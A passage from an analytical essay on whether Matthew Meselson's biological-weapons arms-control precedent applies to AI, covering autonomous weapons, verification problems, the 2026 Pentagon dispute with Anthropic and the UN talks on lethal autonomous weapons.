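Tegmark observed that people now recommend autonomous weapons because they will be cheap, the same reason Meselson had given for opposing biological weapons. Meselson partly agreed, since a terrorist could do serious harm with even one autonomous weapon. But armies already had drones, and he saw "a kind of continuous path" from drones to autonomous weapons. The American military was very interested in them, and he was "not so sure that you could stop it".

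He explained that by continuity he meant the line of weapons that strike a blow, from fists to stones, bows and arrows, bullets, and now drones. An autonomous weapon that fires bullets still strikes a blow, so it continues that line, but poison and disease break with it.

Part of this objection is that if drones become autonomous by small steps, a treaty has no obvious point at which to forbid them. Tegmark agreed that this made the problem harder. The other part is that campaigners can't count on the disgust that germs provoke. Meselson thought people accept weapons that cut or blast far more readily than poison and disease, and an armed drone is one of the former. Although he may not have thought about robots, he had thought about that distinction for decades, so his objection deserves more weight than his disclaimer suggests.

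In his article, Russell cites an old answer to the problem of drawing a line, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Bullets and shells lie on a continuous path of the kind Meselson described, and the diplomats simply picked a weight to divide them. In late 2019, a group that met at Tegmark's house considered a similar rule for autonomous weapons. It would have set a minimum weight and explosive payload to rule out small weapons designed to kill people. Russell thought this would be better than nothing, but he expected manufacturers to keep pushing against the limit. He believed the bans on chemical and biological weapons had worked partly because they were morally simple, which is close to Meselson's point.

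Tegmark also asked about the objection that a ban on autonomous weapons could not be verified, noting that people could have said the same about the BWC. Meselson answered with his principle that inspectors need only a good chance of catching one violation. Tegmark then suggested that stigma could prevent much of the prohibited work. He said that MIT students associate biology with cures, and that anyone secretly trying to make biological weapons there would struggle to recruit a single graduate student. A similar stigma, he suggested, might restrain autonomous weapons even without perfect verification. Meselson said this made "perfect sense".

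Students at an open university are weak evidence for this, because the Soviet Union found biologists for its secret programme. Autonomous weapons may not carry much stigma to begin with. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell described Israeli and Turkish manufacturers that openly advertise autonomous attack. By contrast, governments nearly always hid their biological weapons.

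Meselson also told the Future of Life Institute, unprompted, that cyber warfare, like germ warfare, might erase the distinction between war and peace. This comparison may be a better way to extend his thinking to AI than the one with armed robots, because a cyberattack, like an infection, can do its damage before anyone knows who caused it. Neither he nor Tegmark took the idea further.

### Later uses of the precedent

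In April 2019 the Future of Life Institute gave Meselson its $50,000 Future of Life Award. *Dr. Matthew Meselson Wins 2019 Future of Life Award* (Gronlund, 2019) quoted Daniel Feakes, the head of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, who praised Meselson's "seminal warning in 2000". Tegmark said that Meselson had helped draw a red line in biology and that this should inspire a similar one for AI. Neither applied the warning itself to AI, since Feakes was talking about the life sciences and Tegmark about the ban on biological weapons.

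Writers on AI rarely cite Meselson directly. Joy cited him for the history of the renunciation but did not quote his sentence about every major technology. No prominent work on AI appears to quote that sentence.

People in the AI debate cite the ban itself much more often. Emilia Javorsky, who led the Future of Life Institute's work on autonomous weapons, argued on its podcast in 2021 that people celebrate biotechnology today because governments stigmatised its use as a weapon early on. She said nuclear weapons, by contrast, had held back peaceful nuclear power for decades. This contrast is too simple, because companies selling genetically modified crops faced boycotts a quarter of a century after the BWC took effect, and accidents and high costs also hurt nuclear power.

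Biology has supplied other models. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) pointed to the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, where scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments but recommended that research continue under safety guidelines. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed biological engineering among the dual-use fields worth studying but suggested that controls on AI might end up more like those on cryptography. Algorithms are intangible, run on general-purpose hardware and have a very wide range of lawful uses.

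Campaigners have since applied the precedent to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the speaker listed the biological and chemical weapons conventions as precedents for a proposed treaty, along with agreements on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. The speaker cautioned that these showed only that governments had done similar things before, not that such a treaty would be normal.

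*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, refers to earlier arms control in general terms. Article I of the draft would forbid states to develop superintelligence "by any means" or to permit work that materially advances towards it. The BWC allows work with dangerous germs for peaceful purposes, but the draft makes no such exception for superintelligence, because its authors fear the technology itself as well as its misuse. Their proposal is closer to Joy's relinquishment than to Nixon's.

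Biological weapons also appear in these debates as a danger that AI might increase. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes new biological weapons among the risks that might justify slowing or stopping AI progress, perhaps for decades. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council to support a ban on AI bioweapons (Stanciuc, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, 2026). The BWC already bans all biological weapons, including any designed with AI, so a new agreement would add little unless it also covered AI systems or the companies that build them. A few weeks before Amodei's request, Lewis had dismissed calls for an agreement on this subject as "disconnected from reality" (*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, 2026).

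Some other texts resemble Meselson's but show no sign of his influence. *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, by the blogger dynomight, tells the stories of inventors whose work was used in war. It covers explosives, aviation and nuclear energy, three of Meselson's six examples. The post does not mention AI, although one reader commented, "I feel like this is about AI." The post also includes no technology that escaped the pattern, the possibility that interested Meselson.

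*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, also warns that powerful AI could make terrible weapons affordable, but it explains the past differently. It attributes the small number of states with nuclear or biological weapons mainly to the difficulty and cost of making them, and partly to efforts to stop their spread. On this view, people have had little practice at restraint, and cheaper weapons would remove most of the protection they have relied on.

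Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes a similar argument and recommends that Britain ban superintelligence at home before recruiting other states. Nixon also acted before supporting a treaty, but he was closing one of the world's leading biological weapons programmes, whereas most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. If Meselson was right that the outcome depends mainly on the major powers, a British ban would matter chiefly for its effect on the United States and China.

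## Whether the biological precedent fits AI

Armed forces already use AI in war. *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues, 2026) mentions the use of AI in Ukraine's defence and in the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. One of its Stanford contributors, Michele Elam, wrote that the Pentagon used Anthropic's AI model Claude in that operation and in the war with Iran.

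Some countries also use autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said autonomous drones had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread. Governments can therefore no longer keep AI out of war altogether, but they can still try to prevent particular hostile uses.

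### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic tried to prevent two such uses by contract. It signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The agreement prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", both of which count as hostile exploitation in Meselson's sense.

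According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3 he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered it removed within 180 days.

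The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the government in one case, finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the rehearing that Anthropic requested in October.

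Amy Zegart, another of the Stanford scholars, thinks an unelected company should not set defence policy. She compares Anthropic to the maker of one part of a fighter jet demanding a veto over how the air force flies it. The biological precedent gives her some support, because an elected president, Richard Nixon, closed the American biological weapons programme in 1969. It also shows how little one supplier can achieve alone. Nixon's decision left the country without such a programme, whereas the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI.

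### Military usefulness

The most important difference between the cases is military demand. The developers of biological weapons at Fort Detrick could not find a military service that wanted the weapons, whereas in 2026 the Pentagon punished an AI company for refusing to allow two uses of its product.

The history of other weapons suggests that such differences matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reviews attempts at arms control since antiquity and concludes that states usually give more weight to a weapon's military value than to its horribleness. For example, states have kept nuclear weapons, which are more horrible than chemical weapons, because they give a decisive advantage. Zegart argues that AI already outperforms people in some combat scenarios. She warns that a rigid rule requiring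 human decisions could stop a country from automatically intercepting a nuclear missile.

But AI has many military uses, and a state may value some and fear others. Governments banned lasers meant to blind people permanently but kept those that dazzle them briefly, so armies lost little. Even a useful weapon can fall out of favour, as gas did. CNAS attributes this partly to fear that the enemy would retaliate with gas.

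Fear of retaliation might also restrain two well-armed states from using some AI weapons on each other. It would not protect people who cannot retaliate, such as the Syrians whom Bashar al-Assad attacked with gas. The use of AI for surveillance and repression is therefore harder to prevent than some of its uses in war between equally armed states.

By Meselson's reasoning, the small antipersonnel drones that Stuart Russell warns about look like the best candidate for a ban, because a state with missiles and aircraft should gain less from them than a terrorist group would. But both sides in the war in Ukraine rely heavily on small armed drones, most of them under human control, so armies evidently value such weapons more than they valued biological weapons.

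### Telling peaceful work from hostile work

The BWC separates peaceful from hostile biology by the purpose of the work, but AI has a much wider range of uses. CNAS compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and a pledge to use "no AI" in war to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". Nobody could have said whether such a pledge covered a civilian railway that carried troops. Much military AI does similarly ordinary work, such as predicting when a vehicle will need repairs. But governments regulated particular products of industry, including poison gas and exploding bullets, so the breadth of AI rules out only a general ban.

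Distinguishing between military uses is harder. The BWC forbids every use of disease as a weapon, whereas an agreement on AI would probably have to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. Many proposals do this by requiring a human "in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in the decision to attack. Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology at Stanford, asks whether that describes a pilot who switches on an autopilot that then makes split-second targeting decisions. Two governments could answer this question differently in good faith.

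In *Dual Use Deception* (*International Organization*, 2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this matters for arms control. They consider how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to distinguish, and each inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply embedded. Agreement is hardest when both are true, as they seem to be for AI.

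Both are also largely true of modern biology, and states still agreed to the BWC. But they agreed to it without inspections, which the United States later rejected partly to protect secrets. AI could also end up with a ban that nobody can check, which would probably do little to restrain states that want the weapon.

### How easily the capability spreads

Meselson's worry that others could cheaply copy American work applies even more strongly to AI. Someone who steals a culture of anthrax must still grow, process and disperse it, whereas a stolen AI model will run on any suitable computer.

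But a president could not stop this by closing a state programme, as Nixon did, because companies develop AI for civilian customers and would continue even if every army gave it up. A small group could fit a commercial quadcopter with image-recognition software written for another purpose. CNAS therefore doubts that governments can "bottle up" AI, and adds that an agreement becomes harder to reach as more countries have to comply.

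Meselson's argument requires that the major powers can control hostile use, and with AI their control depends on the weapon. Only a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, can afford to train the most capable models. While that lasts, the major powers can still control any hostile use that needs such a model. They have much less control over a drone that recognises a human figure, because it needs only a small model and cheap parts.

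### Checking compliance

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studied five international arrangements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. It concluded that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification, because inspections were vital to the nuclear and chemical agreements and their absence weakened the BWC.

These cases also show that inspectors often depend on other people to reveal hidden programmes. Defectors exposed the secret Soviet biological programme. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Inspections do not guarantee compliance either, since Syria used chemical weapons while belonging to a treaty with inspectors.

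CNAS puts less weight on formal inspections. States have largely kept some agreements that lack them, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and CNAS argues that compliance depends on whether rivals can observe a violation by any means. Doctors can recognise the wound from an expanding bullet. But investigators who recover a drone after a strike may still be unable to tell whether a person chose the target.

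Software also undermines Meselson's principle that inspectors need only a good chance of finding one violation. Suppose 20 of a state's 1,000 drones carry forbidden software. Inspectors who examine 50 at random have nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. But a state can change software faster than it can build a germ factory. It could keep all 1,000 drones legal until a war starts and then update them overnight, so inspections before the war would find no violations.

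CNAS suggests several ways around this problem. Governments could monitor software continuously or build restrictions into hardware, though both need better technology. They could regulate observable behaviour, such as how close an unmanned warship may come to another vessel. They could also limit size, weight or payload, which are hard to change after an inspection. Cold War treaties took this approach by limiting whole classes of missile, not just the nuclear-armed ones, because a nuclear missile can look like a conventional one.

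Another option is to monitor the computers that developers use to train the largest models. These computers fill data centres, which are harder to hide than a small biological laboratory. But finding a data centre does not reveal what its models are for, and monitoring would miss small models that run on drones.

### Applying Article I to three systems

Article I of the BWC applies only to germs, toxins and the equipment for using them as weapons, so it does not ban any kind of AI as such. It would ban an AI targeting system designed to spray anthrax, but not one designed to fire bullets.

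A treaty could borrow the wording and forbid AI systems that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The result would depend heavily on the system:

- **A general-purpose model** would nearly always be legal, because the same model can write software, tutor children and choose targets. With germs, quantity gives an inspector some evidence of purpose, since a vaccine laboratory has no need for tonnes of anthrax. A single copy of a model can serve both a hospital and a secret police force. The rule would have to apply to what people do with the model, and even then it would miss hostile uses that nobody outside could see.

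- **An autonomous targeting system** has no peaceful purpose if its job is to kill people, so the rule would appear to ban it. But the same reasoning would ban rifles, which also exist to kill people. States could avoid that by relying on the word "protective". In the BWC this allows work on things like masks and vaccines, but an army could apply it to almost any weapon it called defensive. A workable treaty would need another test, such as whether the system attacks people or whether a person approves each attack.

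- **A model built to design pathogens** fits the borrowed wording best. If a government built it to make a deadlier virus for use as a weapon, the rule would forbid it. The existing BWC would probably forbid the project too, because it bans developing such a virus by any method. But a vaccine company might build nearly the same model to predict how a virus will mutate, and that would be legal. The rule would not stop the company from publishing a model that somebody else then misused.

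One of the Stanford contributors, who writes software for designing drugs, describes that last problem from experience. Published research shows that such software can also design toxins. The researcher still favours publishing new methods so that others can test them, and relies on the companies that make DNA and proteins to refuse dangerous orders. AI may be able to disguise a dangerous sequence so that their screening misses it. If so, governments would need controls on manufacturing as well as a rule about purpose.

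A ban defined by purpose is harder to evade by changing the technology. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, so Germany released gas from canisters in the First World War. A rule about purpose would have covered both methods. CNAS recommends this approach for technologies that are still changing, because negotiators are bad at predicting technical details. But such a rule doesn't address harm that nobody intends, which is what advocates of a treaty on superintelligence mainly fear.

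### A ban, limits on spread, or narrower rules

Russell favours a treaty that bans lethal autonomous weapons altogether. Some historical evidence supports such a simple rule. In the early twentieth century, governments tried to restrict which targets submarines and bombers could attack, but in wartime they attacked the forbidden targets too. CNAS found that complete bans, such as those on blinding lasers and exploding bullets, have usually held better.

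A ban on autonomous drones would be hard to check because nobody can see whether a drone is autonomous. CNAS suggests that governments worried about swarms of small drones could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. This would be much easier to check, and it resembles the minimum weight that Russell thought better than nothing. But armies would have to give up a weapon they already depend on.

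Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, proposes limiting the spread of autonomous weapons instead of banning them. This would require less of the major powers, which could keep their own weapons while restricting sales to others. His proposal resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries joined even though five states kept their bombs. That treaty is some evidence against Meselson's view that the United States could hardly persuade others to give up a weapon it was still making.

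Unlike nuclear weapons, however, small autonomous drones do not need rare materials. Trager's approach should work better for large and complex systems that only a few countries can build. Even for those systems, exporters would have to cooperate. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates states' export controls on arms and dual-use goods, decide by consensus. Wasil and colleagues note that other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists.

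The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended a narrower ban since 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and restrict the rest. Armies could keep automatic missile defences, so Zegart's best example would not count against this ban. The ban would not solve the problem of hidden software, but it would let governments condemn any use of the forbidden weapons without arguing about every other kind of military AI. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urges states to act now to preserve human control over the use of force.

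Of these proposals, a ban on weapons that target people is the closest to the biological precedent, because it forbids one hostile use without restricting the technology itself. It might also benefit from some of the moral disgust that helped the BWC, though Meselson doubted that drones would provoke much. Export limits could slow the spread of the larger systems while governments negotiate.

### The UN talks

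Governments are negotiating over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On September 5 the convention's 128 members agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons.

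A week-long conference in Geneva that November was supposed to decide what to do with this work. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Nearly 100 countries supported a binding ban, but the United States and others opposed a specific mandate to negotiate one, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Campaigners also blamed Russia for obstruction.

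The members settled on a compromise early on November 21. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that they will "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, with rules that could be binding or optional. António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin in 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

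The Swiss view has some basis, since the members now have an agreed definition and a deadline for proposals. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block the final text. The countries that want a ban could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind the states whose choices Meselson thought mattered most.
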